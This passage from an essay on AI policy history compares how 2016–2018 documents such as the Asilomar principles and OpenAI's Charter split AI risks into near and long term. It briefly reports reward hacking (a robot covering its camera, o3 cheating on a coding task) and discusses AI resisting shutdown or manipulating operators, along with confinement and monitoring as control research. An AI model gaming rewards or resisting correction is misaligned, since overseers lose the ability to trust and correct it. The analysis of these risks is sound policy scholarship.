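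Common sense would help with the mop example, but it would help less with reward hacking, because a robot might understand that its designer wants a clean floor and still cover its camera if that earns a higher score. OpenAI's o3 later cheated on a programming task in much this way. The Council's summary made accidents easier for officials to understand, but it left out the possibility that a system could know what people want and still do something else.

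The Council also connected safety with fairness, a topic that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had set aside. It discussed both in one chapter and called them related "at a technical level". In both fields, engineers try to avoid unintended results and to produce evidence that failures are unlikely.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt illustrates the connection with a hypothetical website that trains a program to detect false names. The program learns that a first name is more likely to be false if nobody else in the data has it. This rule may work well for the population as a whole, since people who invent names often choose fanciful ones. But members of a small ethnic group with distinctive first names are more likely to have a name that appears only once, so the program will wrongly reject more of them, even if the data represents the population accurately and the developers have no prejudice.

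The developers in this example gave the program a reasonable task and got a result they did not want, like the designer of the cleaning robot. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended the same remedy for unintended outcomes in general, which was for engineers to make a long list of bad outcomes and test for each one. This would catch many errors, but only those that somebody thought of beforehand.

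The Council treated fairness and safety together, grouping these problems by how they arise, as Amodei and his colleagues had done. It used time horizons mainly to separate superintelligence from all other concerns.

### Long-term research in the Strategic Plan

The first of the Strategic Plan's seven strategies for federal research is to "make long-term investments in AI research". Here "long-term" refers to how long research takes to produce benefits. The Council expected them in five years, ten years or more, and pointed out that deep learning and the World Wide Web both took over 30 years to develop from foundations laid in the 1960s. Companies tend to neglect such work because they cannot be sure of profiting from it.

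In this sense, research on cleaner data, faster chips or a more reliable household robot can all be long-term without involving a dangerous machine. The October report uses the word the same way when it recommends that the government prioritise "basic and long-term AI research". A reader who saw only that recommendation could easily mistake it for a response to long-term concerns about superintelligence.

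The first strategy also includes research to build general AI. The Council wrote that most AI researchers thought general AI was decades away and that achieving it would take a long, sustained effort. The first report used the same timeline as a reason to give the dangers of general AI little weight in current policy. These positions are consistent, because research can begin long before regulation is useful. But if the government funds research to build general AI sooner, it has a stronger reason to study the dangers at the same time.

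The third strategy, on ethics and law, quotes the short-term part of the 2015 agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. The quotation is about what good behaviour means in each area where people use AI.

Long-term concerns about very capable AI appear in the fourth strategy, on safety and security. Most of it covers problems that existing systems already had. They can meet conditions that nobody tested, behave unpredictably after learning on the job, or pursue a goal that their programmer stated badly. The last subsection has the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". In it, the Council considered systems that might eventually improve themselves by rewriting their own software, and called for research on four kinds of protection:

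- Self-monitoring would check whether a system's behaviour still matched its designers' original goals.
- Confinement would keep a system from getting out while people evaluated it.
- Value learning would let a system infer the goals and intentions of its users.
- Provably resistant values would stay the same when a system modified itself.

"Long-term" in this subsection refers to capability, since the research is for systems that can rewrite themselves, regardless of when they arrive. The list closely resembles the long-term part of the 2015 agenda. The Council cited that agenda, along with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI.

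The Council's list omits an important topic, corrigible systems, which let people switch them off or change them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had called for such systems. Values that resist modification are useful if the designers chose the right ones, but the same resistance could make a mistake harder to correct, so the list would have been better with both kinds of research.

The subsection is only one paragraph long, but it made the control of self-improving machines an official research priority of the US government. It did not guarantee any money for that research, because the Plan let each agency choose its own projects. The Council also did not specify how much of the government's spending on unclassified AI research, roughly $1.1 billion in 2015, should go to safety.

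The government later revised the Plan twice. The National Science and Technology Council's 2019 update of *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* builds on the 2016 version, and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* combines relevant text from both earlier versions with new material.

### Jobs over the next decade or two

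The White House covered the economy in a separate report because the October report's writers thought a separate group could handle the subject better. A White House page with the same title as the December 2016 report described its subject as how AI would transform the economy "over the coming years and decades". Most of the report's figures cover only the next decade or two.

Estimates of the share of jobs threatened by automation ranged from 9% to 47%. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced the higher figure by asking AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace. The lower figure came from researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They reasoned that machines take over individual tasks, and that most occupations include some tasks that are hard to automate.

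The Executive Office used a similar method for self-driving vehicles and estimated that they could eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of the roughly 3.7 million jobs in the occupations it examined. For each occupation, economists multiplied the number of jobs by the share that automation might threaten. They put that share at 80% to 100% for the about 1.68 million drivers of heavy trucks, which gives 1.34 to 1.68 million jobs. For school bus drivers, the share was only 30% to 40%, because somebody still has to look after the children. The estimate does not subtract new jobs, and the Executive Office warned that the changes might take years or decades.

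Using Frey and Osborne's figures, White House economists calculated that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, but only 4% of those paying more than $40. To put the totals in context, they pointed out that shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6% of American jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. But the same report cites evidence that people who lose their jobs this way can still earn at least 10% less than before a decade later.

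The economists also argued that most of their proposals, such as better education and stronger unemployment insurance, would be important regardless of AI. This resembles the October argument about superintelligence. But they added that the proposals would become more important if AI changed the economy a great deal, and that the government would need to consider stronger measures if many people lost their jobs. Their recommended response therefore depended on the size of the problem, while the response in the October argument mostly did not.

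The Executive Office covered the most extreme possibility, that AI might replace much of human work, in a separate box. If that happened, society might have to find another way to distribute income. The Office called the scenario speculative and included it to encourage discussion.

### What the White House gained

Setting long-term concerns aside let agencies start with problems they already had the power to address, without having to decide whether superintelligence was possible. The Council advised them to check first whether existing rules covered a risk and then adapt the rules if necessary. The Federal Aviation Administration had already done this for small commercial drones. From August 2016 it allowed them to fly in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator, and it planned to relax the limits as evidence of safety accumulated. In September, the Department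 of Transportation published a 15-point safety assessment for makers of self-driving cars.

This approach also suited the people who had written in, among whom the Council reported a general consensus that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable "at this time". A proposal to license advanced AI would have been hard to write in 2016 and would have met strong opposition. But relying on existing agencies had the same weakness as the AI100 panel's division by domain, because no agency was responsible for a system that could work in every domain.

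The White House was more careful about superintelligence than the AI100 panel, which a month earlier had called superhuman robots probably impossible. The Council thought harmful superintelligence "might someday become possible" and deserved some attention, but should not be the main driver of policy. Sceptics could accept this position because it required almost nothing of them, while people who were worried got official acknowledgement of the danger and a recommendation to fund research.

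MIRI, whose staff had worked on superintelligence for years, called the result "very promising". It singled out the advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and quoted the passage on superintelligence at length, including the sentence about "little impact on current policy". Its welcome is understandable, because in 2009 the AAAI panel had suggested reassuring the public that loss of control was unlikely, and seven years later the White House recommended research on how to prevent it.

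## What did the Asilomar principles place under "longer-term issues"?

The Future of Life Institute published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles in January 2017, two years after its Puerto Rico conference, and placed the last five under the heading "Longer-term Issues". People who sign them agree to avoid assuming a limit on what AI could do, to prepare for advanced AI and its worst risks in proportion to the stakes, to keep self-improving systems under strict control, and to develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit. None of the five specifies a date. Value alignment and human control are in an earlier group, "Ethics and Values", although both would matter even more with very capable AI.

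### The conference at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held its second conference on beneficial AI from 5 to 8 January 2017, at the Californian conference centre where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, sat on the organising committee. According to the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), 146 people attended, nearly twice as many as in Puerto Rico. They included Google co-founder Larry Page, psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and American Civil Liberties Union executive director Anthony Romero.

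The conference programme, which Ariel Conn posted in *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), put economics on the first afternoon, law and ethics on the last morning, and the sessions on human-level AI and superintelligence in between. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, thought this order helped. He joked in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that researchers could say they had come to hear about unemployed Go players, and had only listened to Elon Musk on superintelligence because they were in the area.

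One speaker described a postdoc who had studied AI safety in secret and later learned that his professor was doing the same. Alexander thought the conference made it common knowledge that everyone considered research on aligning AI's goals valuable, whether or not everyone really did. That would have been enough for people like the postdoc and the professor to talk to each other.

### How a principle got onto the list

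The organisers began by reviewing existing reports on AI, compiling a long list of views on how to manage it, and merging those that overlapped. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the principles, described them in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) as "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, including those from Stanford and the White House.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers surveyed participants before the conference and revised the list of principles. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list, added several principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

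That is a high threshold, but it applied to each principle separately. If all 146 participants voted, up to 14 could have rejected any given principle. If different people rejected each of the five longer-term principles, as many as 70 could have rejected at least one. The rule therefore guarantees only that at least 76 participants, or 52%, supported all five. The real figure was probably higher, since people who reject one principle about superintelligence are likely to reject others too.

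A 90% rule also favours general wording, because each specific demand gives somebody a reason to object. Alexander called most of the candidates "generic platitudes" and found it funny to watch brilliant people debate them. His own table had a calm discussion led by a Harvard philosopher, but he heard that people at other tables nearly came to blows. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), Selman recalled an easier discussion, in which his table found most of the principles very reasonable and changed a few.

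### Three groups of principles

The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

| Group | Numbers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research Issues | 1–5 | Beneficial goals, funding, links with policymakers, research culture, avoiding races that cut corners on safety |
| Ethics and Values | 6–18 | Safety, transparency, responsibility, value alignment, privacy, shared benefits, human control, autonomous weapons |
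| Longer-term Issues | 19–23 | Capability caution, importance, risks, recursive self-improvement, common good |

The organisers did not say when the longer term begins. In the Future of Life Institute's *January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they wrote that a major change was coming "over unknown timescales". Four of the five longer-term principles are about how capable AI might become. The other, on risks, covers any AI system and singles out the worst harms.

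### Capability caution

Under Principle 19, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus among experts. People could sign it without expecting superintelligence, as long as they did not rule it out. Like the home-insurance argument of 2015, the principle therefore suits people with very different forecasts. It is hard to reconcile with the AI100 panel's remark four months earlier that superhuman robots were probably impossible.

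The wording is slightly one-sided, since it warns against assuming a limit but not against assuming that there is none. Selman read it as ruling out both assumptions. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) instead explained the principle as meaning that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits. That is a much stronger claim, because a person can doubt that AI will stop at the human level without planning as if it could do anything.

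The institute interviewed 15 AI researchers and other experts about the principles, and those Conn asked about this one agreed with it for quite different reasons:

- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared it to cryptography, where designers prepare for the worst case. He wanted safety researchers to assume that AI will become "maximally capable".
- Stefano Ermon of Stanford thought that the future was too hard to predict, so people should play it safe.
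- Guruduth Banavar of IBM did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could be.
- Francesca Rossi, also of IBM, was thinking of AI that helps people make better decisions, and saw no upper limit to what the two could do together.

Yampolskiy and Ermon read the principle as a precaution, while Banavar and Rossi read it more as encouragement. Yampolskiy added that if the worst-case assumption proved wrong, people would still be in great shape, but this doesn't account for the downsides of the precautions.

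In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle but disliked that it seemed to suggest an immediate danger of superhuman general AI. He was more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists programming an AI system to kill people. The principle does not mention an immediate danger, but Weld was also reacting to the conference, where he said a number of people had believed in one.

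### Importance and risks

Principle 20 states that advanced AI might profoundly change "the history of life on Earth", and that people should plan for it with care and resources proportionate to that change. The principle does not define "advanced" or commit its signers to a budget.

The interviews in Conn's *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (2017) show how differently people read the principle. Yampolskiy thought it was about human-level AI, which he expected to be the most important event in human history. Banavar supported it just as strongly but thought autonomous AI was too far off, and had in mind AI working with people on health, education and the environment. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who ran the organisation AI-Austin, expected profound change before AI became "advanced". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought the sentence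 would be equally true of the steam engine or fire.

Principle 21 deals with catastrophic and existential risks. An existential risk could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. Signers agree that efforts to reduce AI risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact normally means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so this principle comes closest to a formula for how much effort a risk warrants.

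Lin worried that very large harms would overwhelm the formula. His example was a catastrophe that affects everyone but has a probability of only 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. Whether he was right depends on whether future people count. Multiplying that probability by the 7.5 billion or so people alive in 2017 gives an expected loss of 75 lives, which is less than that of many ordinary hazards. But if extinction would also prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, the expected loss is 100 million lives, and the risk outweighs almost everything else. Signers did not have to agree on whether to count future people, so two of them could apply the same principle and reach very different budgets.

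Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised another objection in Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017). He thought the attention a risk gets should depend on how much good that attention would do, which may not match the size of the risk. Suppose one risk is expected to kill 1,000 people and another 100. If a year of research would remove 1% of the larger risk or half of the smaller one, it would save 10 lives if spent on the larger and 50 if spent on the smaller. A signer who followed principle 21 literally would still put most of the effort into the larger risk. The home-insurance argument also didn't account for how much good the effort would do.

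Most of the people Conn interviewed thought principle 21 was about longer-term risks, but Weld applied it to narrow AI as well. He pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, could not hurt anyone, while a much less intelligent automated system lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. He concluded that immediate danger depends more on what a system has the power to do than on how intelligent it is. His argument is a good reason not to treat "catastrophic" as another word for "long-term", and the text of the principle supports him, since it covers AI systems in general.

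### Self-improvement and the common good

Principle 22, the most specific of the five, requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The rule applies only if somebody builds such a system, so signers do not have to believe that an intelligence explosion will happen. The workshop before the conference included a panel called "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?", and supporters of all three answers could accept the principle.

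The rule depends on what the designers intended. If researchers use an AI system to help write its successor, they could argue that nobody designed it to improve itself, even though the result might be much the same. But a malicious program that used machine learning and copied itself across a network would fall under the rule even if it weren't especially intelligent. The AAAI panel had treated malicious software that learns about its victims as a shorter-term concern.

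Principle 23 is the only one that mentions superintelligence. Signers agree that people should develop it only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, "rather than one state or organization". This would rule out a government or company building superintelligence to gain power over everyone else. Lin thought this might be the most ambitious principle, because somebody has to decide which ideals people share, and everyone will recommend their own.

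The principle also assumes that developing superintelligence can be acceptable. In 2025, however, the institute called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute's website lists more than 106,000 signatures on that statement.

The principles on self-improvement and the common good, which would have restricted developers of advanced AI the most, received the least public discussion. The Future of Life Institute began a series of articles on individual principles, including one each on capability caution, importance and risks. But no title in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* concerns self-improvement or the common good.

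### Value alignment outside the longer-term group

Principle 10 calls for designing highly autonomous systems so that people can be sure their goals and behaviour will match human values. The institute's annual report lists value alignment among the "near-term issues", together with privacy and transparency. This reverses the earlier classification: the 2015 research agenda had put the learning of human values in its long-term part, and the White House's Strategic Plan had also treated value alignment as long-term.

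Many signers saw the same problem in the systems they were already building. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, said that robots would "optimize whatever we tell them to do" rather than revolt, so people had to specify the right thing. Rossi wanted the principle to cover systems that only advise a person, as well as autonomous ones. Yoshua Bengio supported the principle but told Conn, in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017), that "assured" was too strong, since perfect alignment might not be possible.

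Some principles outside the longer-term group also apply to very capable AI. One is that systems should be safe throughout their operational lifetime, and another is that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. Principle 17, under "Ethics and Values", is explicitly about "highly advanced AI systems", and under it whoever controls them should not undermine the social and civic processes on which society depends. Principle 5, under "Research Issues", is against cutting corners on safety, which Alexander reported some participants feared would happen among teams racing to build superintelligence.

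The principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons is more plausibly about the present. Walsh said that the race was already happening and that armies would be using "stupid AI", which could not tell soldiers from civilians. More capable AI could make the weapons more accurate and the race more dangerous, so even this topic is both a short-term and a long-term concern.

As a result, the longer-term principles are mostly about how much care signers should take, while the properties that would make an advanced system safe are mainly in the middle group. This had the advantage of presenting alignment and human control as normal requirements for any AI system, which a sceptic could accept without thinking about superintelligence. But a policymaker who read only the last five principles would learn little about what would make a superintelligence safe.

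The principles also omit some long-term problems. None of the 23 mentions a system that resists being switched off, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had treated as a central problem in 2015. Participants did discuss it. Alexander described a proposal for AI systems that are uncertain about what people want, and so would have a reason to let a person who may know better turn them off.

Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, noted that the two transparency principles cover only court decisions and harm caused by AI. He thought this was much too narrow if AI might transform life on Earth, as principles 19 and 20 suggest.

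### What the institute gained

By the end of 2017, 1,273 AI researchers had signed the principles, including leading figures in the field, and the total has since reached 5,720 signatures. Tegmark wrote in the annual report that the 2015 letter was worded "in vague terms", whereas the principles had "real teeth" because they mentioned superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and existential risk.

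Soares, by contrast, wanted a version of the risks principle with "more teeth", rather than one that "quickly mentions 'existential risk'" without giving it any content. His own version said that machines able to learn and plan as well as people across many domains would, if mishandled, pose enormous risks of accidents worldwide. Getting 90% of the participants to support that version would probably have been harder.

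Researchers in the field had hidden their interest in safety, so agreeing to print the words was progress, and Tegmark could reasonably call it a milestone. But the signatures do not show that 1,273 researchers thought superintelligence was a serious danger. Weld signed although he was "a little bit torn", and Bengio signed to "send a message" despite disagreeing with some of the wording. The interviews also come from a sympathetic sample, because the institute interviewed its own guests about why they had signed.

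The agreement also affected funding. In December 2017 the institute launched a second grant competition, only for research on the safety of general AI, explaining that near-term safety research was now more firmly established. The 2015 programme had supported mostly short-term work, so the institute had become more willing to fund its main concern openly.

California's legislature endorsed the principles, including those on superintelligence, in a 2018 resolution. This was less than two years after the White House had advised that fears about superintelligence should barely affect policy. A later resolution, the legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), reprints the principles, including the section on longer-term issues. Such resolutions express the legislature's opinion and do not bind companies.

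### Publicity or regulation

Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan give the most detailed criticism of the principles in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They accept that the list was among the first of its kind and influenced later ones, but argue that it promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They also argue that it kept the public out of the debate and strengthened the AI industry's control over its own rules.

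The 2017 conference that produced the principles has been compared with the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA that made Asilomar famous. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, after a voluntary pause in some experiments, and discussed laboratory hazards they understood. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the results into guidelines for the research it funded. Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 meeting, later warned that this approach would come too late once company scientists dominated a field. Many participants in the 2017 conference worked for companies developing AI or had invested in them, and no funding agency turned the principles into conditions for grants.

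Some of the criticism is less accurate. The institute counted 146 attendees, not the more than 1,000 that Blue and Hogan report. Only two of the five main sessions were about human-level AI or superintelligence, although Blue and Hogan write that the conference focused on doomsday speculation. The caption of the group photograph includes Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, whom they list among the absent scholars. Their complaint about the conference's emphasis does have some support from Weld, a participant who also thought it had neglected nearer-term risks.

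Their point about participation is stronger. The only voters were people the institute had invited, and people who might lose their jobs or be denied parole because of AI had no say in the wording. A principle such as "shared prosperity" might have been quite different if those people had helped write it.

The claim that the principles substituted for regulation is harder to establish. Blue and Hogan do not identify a law that any government dropped or delayed because of the principles. The Future of Life Institute's later record is the best argument against the claim. In 2023 the institute quoted the importance principle in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and later that year it co-signed a letter in favour of licensing AI. In February 2026, in a statement on its website, Tegmark said that safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's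 internal policy" and asked lawmakers to act.

This is a better defense of the institute than of the companies whose leaders signed. A company could point to the principles as evidence of its good intentions while opposing any law that would enforce them, and the text gave nobody the power to object. Lin, who had seen this problem in April 2017, considered principles much better than nothing but warned that people were "in for a rough ride" if principles were the "primary line of defense".

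## How did other documents of 2016–2018 use time horizons?

By 2018, social scientists, engineers, security experts and an AI company had joined the Future of Life Institute and the White House in sorting AI risks by time horizon. The AI Now symposium and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covered only the next few years. The engineers' association IEEE, the company OpenAI and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote about much more capable AI without saying when it would arrive.

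### AI Now and the next five to ten years

The AI Now symposium took place in New York on 7 July 2016, with the White House as a partner. Its subtitle limited it to social and economic implications "in the Near-Term". Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, founder of Google's Open Research Group, chaired it. According to the AI Now Institute, which grew out of the event, 100 experts attended a closed workshop during the day and a free public programme in the evening. They discussed inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. The AI Now 2016 Report summarised the discussions and made recommendations for people who build, use, govern or assess AI in the near term.

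NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016) gives the horizon as "the next five to 10 years", when people would have to make crucial decisions. But the organisers cared more about whether a system was already affecting people than about dates. Crawford called the topics "the structural issues of the present", and asked who benefits from AI systems, who decides how they work and who faces the risks. One panel topic was what to do with footage from police body cameras.

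Crawford and Whittaker argued in *Artificial intelligence is hard to see* that present AI systems needed urgent attention because they already influenced which prisoners went free and which news people saw, and some of their judgements were causing harm. According to Boing Boing's *We need a new science of measurement to figure out when AI* (2016), the main worry was that important institutions were adopting these systems before anyone had rigorously studied their accuracy or effects. The software might still turn out to be fairer than the people it replaced, so Crawford and Whittaker wanted a new discipline to measure the effects of current AI.

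This reasoning fits a near-term limit because a researcher can compare a court's decisions before and after it starts using a risk-scoring program, but cannot measure what a machine does before it exists. Crawford had another reason. She thought fears about future AI were distracting researchers from deployed systems, as Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that October.

A ten-year limit works better for decisions than for their effects. A company may decide within five years to automate a warehouse, but the White House's economists noted that displaced workers may still earn less a decade later. A study of inequality that stopped after ten years would miss part of that harm.

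AI Now kept its near-term horizon when it became a permanent institute at New York University. In *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) raised questions about "our present and near future". The institute also chose safety and critical infrastructure as one of its four core subjects, so it did not leave safety to people who worried about superintelligence.

### A separate chapter in "Ethically Aligned Design"

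IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016 as a draft for public comment. IEEE is a professional association with more than 400,000 members and also writes technical standards. Over 100 contributors worked in committees, each with its own chapter. They aimed to start a public discussion about aligning AI with moral values and to suggest new standards. Three standards projects were already under way, including one on transparency and one on data privacy.

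Seven of the eight chapters cover subjects such as personal data, autonomous weapons and law. The committee for the remaining chapter, "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", gave no date for either kind of AI. It judged capability by how complex an objective a system can pursue, how independently it works and how many domains it can work in. The committee wrote that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as these increase.

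In the most useful part of the chapter, IEEE's committee argued that safety may be hard to add later. The home-insurance argument of 2015 had left open whether research on future AI could wait until people knew what the systems looked like. The committee's example was the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. C's designers chose this method because it was elegant and saved memory, but it made it easier for programs to write past the space reserved for a text, an error that attackers were still exploiting in 2016. If the designers had thought about security, they might have avoided decades of trouble.

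The committee expected AI methods to differ in a similar way. Evolution produced human brains by trial and error, and redesigning a brain to hold unchecked power safely would be extremely difficult. An AI system produced by pure trial and error might be just as hard to correct, while a more understandable design might be easier. The committee therefore advised teams to choose a method with safety in mind when they begin work on a system they intend to make highly capable.

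That is a good reason to start early, but starting early helps only if a team can tell in advance which methods will be easier to align. The C designers chose between two known ways of storing text, whereas an AI team in 2016 had much less idea of what its options would lead to.

The committee also wanted systems to be "safe by design", meaning safe even without extra precautions if everything went to plan. A system that would manipulate its operators if it had the means would fail this test. The committee recommended that teams set up review boards and agree beforehand on events that trigger a special review, such as rapid self-improvement or a system's refusal to accept correction.

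A separate chapter let IEEE's committee discuss superintelligence in detail without asking the lawyers or the data-protection experts to take a position on it. The division was not complete, however, as another chapter covers aligning systems with a community's values and is mostly about ordinary systems. A month later, the Asilomar principles also put value alignment outside their longer-term group. The committee also recommended developing highly capable AI only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", a phrase from Bostrom's 2014 book that reappeared in the last Asilomar principle.

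The separate chapter survived revision. The outline of the second version on Explore AI Ethics (2017) still has it, under the same title.

### Five years of malicious use

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" appeared on 21 February 2018. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions and followed a two-day workshop in Oxford (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). It was meant to help people forecast, prevent and limit the harm that attackers could do with AI.

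Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, divided the threats by what an attack endangers:

- **Digital security** covers attacks on computers and their users, such as automated hacking and fraud with imitated voices.
- **Physical security** covers attacks with drones and other machines, including attacks that make self-driving cars crash.
- **Political security** covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake videos.

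Many of these attacks already existed, but AI could reduce the labour they require. In spear phishing, for instance, an attacker researches a victim and writes a convincing personal message. This works better than sending everyone the same message, but takes far more work. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a criminal sends a million identical emails and fools one person in 10,000, which makes 100 victims. With the same effort, the criminal could write 200 personal messages and fool one in ten, which makes 20. If AI could write a million personal messages that fool one in 100, there would be 10,000 victims. Attackers would no longer have to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well.

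In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, Jackie manages an office robot that its manufacturer guarantees nobody can hack. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains. She answers an advertisement for them and opens an infected brochure, and the attackers steal her password when she next logs in to the robot. Proofs about the robot's software don't prevent this attack, because it targets the robot's administrator.

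*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considered only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were "plausible in the next 5 years". It also considered only cases where a person or organisation sets out to undermine somebody else's security. This excluded mass unemployment and a "race to the bottom" in which competing AI developers neglect safety. The report called such threats "real, important, and urgent", so it did not exclude them for being distant or minor. It also placed the implications of AI that outperforms people at every task outside its primary scope, although most researchers in a survey it cited thought such AI was more likely than not within 50 years.

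The two limits let people with very different views of advanced AI write together, because they could agree that criminals might soon automate spear phishing without agreeing about superintelligence. Many of the authors worked at organisations known for their concern about advanced AI, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Two authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work. Other authors came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

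The five-year limit also restricted the threats that Brundage and colleagues covered much more than the remedies they suggested. They proposed assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, and monitoring resources that AI developers need. Both measures could still be useful if AI became far more capable. In their conclusion, they discussed powerful later systems with a "just add your own goals" property, which anyone could direct at a harmful purpose, and they thought preparation for these systems should begin immediately. A researcher worried mainly about advanced AI could therefore do relevant work while writing about attacks that security experts already recognised.

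The publicity gave a longer time horizon than the report itself. The University of Cambridge announced a forecast for "the next decade" and called the danger "clear and present", while BusinessWorld's *Security experts raise the alarm over ‘malicious use’ of AI tech* described scenarios for the next five to ten years. Readers of either could have thought the authors had tried to predict technology twice as far ahead as they had.

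### Long-term safety in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI, which had helped to produce the report on malicious use, published its Charter in April 2018. The Charter sets out the principles OpenAI promised to follow in pursuing its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and wrote that the timeline to AGI was uncertain.

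One of the four headings in OpenAI's Charter is "Long-term safety". Under it, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to use that research. It also promised that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

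The promise addresses a kind of race that Brundage and colleagues left out. Suppose a leading laboratory needs a year of safety work before it can finish an AGI system, and OpenAI is six months behind. The leader may cut the safety work short for fear of losing its lead. If OpenAI joins the project instead, the leader can take the full year and has more people to do the work.

OpenAI decides whether the conditions apply, so it could judge that a rival is not careful enough, or has only a 40% chance of success, and keep competing. Two laboratories with the same promise could each believe that they are ahead, and neither would stop. The promise also does not cover a race against a reckless project, where cutting corners would be most dangerous. OpenAI's reluctance to help such a project is understandable, but the Charter offers no other way to slow that race.

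"Long-term" in the OpenAI Charter's heading "Long-term safety" refers to AGI, a level of capability, since the commitment under it could take effect when AGI was only two years away. That is a shorter period than AI Now or "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" considered. OpenAI mentioned AI's effects before AGI under a different heading, "Technical leadership", and said it would try to lead in areas relevant to its mission. The Charter's first principle also commits OpenAI to avoid enabling harmful uses of less advanced AI.

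OpenAI later moved away from treating AGI as a single event to prepare for. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and argues that developers learn to make the next system safe by using the current one. On that view, much long-term safety work is also work on current products.

The status of the promise to stop competing is less certain. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that OpenAI's newer principles, from April 2026, omit it. After that, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise in it.

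### Dafoe's agenda for advanced AI

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the malicious use report with 25 others, took nearly the opposite approach in his own work six months later. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), first released in full on 27 August 2018, set out a research agenda for political scientists, economists and others on how humanity should manage the arrival of advanced AI. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

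He used "advanced AI" to mean systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, whether or not they were general. He concentrated on AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He explained in the preface that he focused on extreme risks because he was writing for researchers, policymakers and donors who already gave them priority. He added that this focus did not necessarily mean extreme outcomes were likely or the most important.

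Dafoe also gave reasons that might persuade other readers. Companies have little incentive to prevent harms that fall mainly on other countries or later generations, so few people were working on them. Transformative AI might also arrive soon. He reported that AI experts saw roughly a 10% chance of it within ten years and a 25% chance within 20. Less than two years earlier, the White House had called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, a phrase few readers would take to mean a 25% chance.

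These figures come from a survey question about AI that is better than all humans at all tasks, and Dafoe warned that the respondents were not expert forecasters. But AI could change the balance of military power long before it reached that level, so if the respondents were right, the chance of a transformation would probably be higher than the figures suggest.

His four sources of catastrophic risk make the same point:

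- Governments could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow.
- AI could make a war between great powers more likely, for example by giving one side an advantage if it strikes first.
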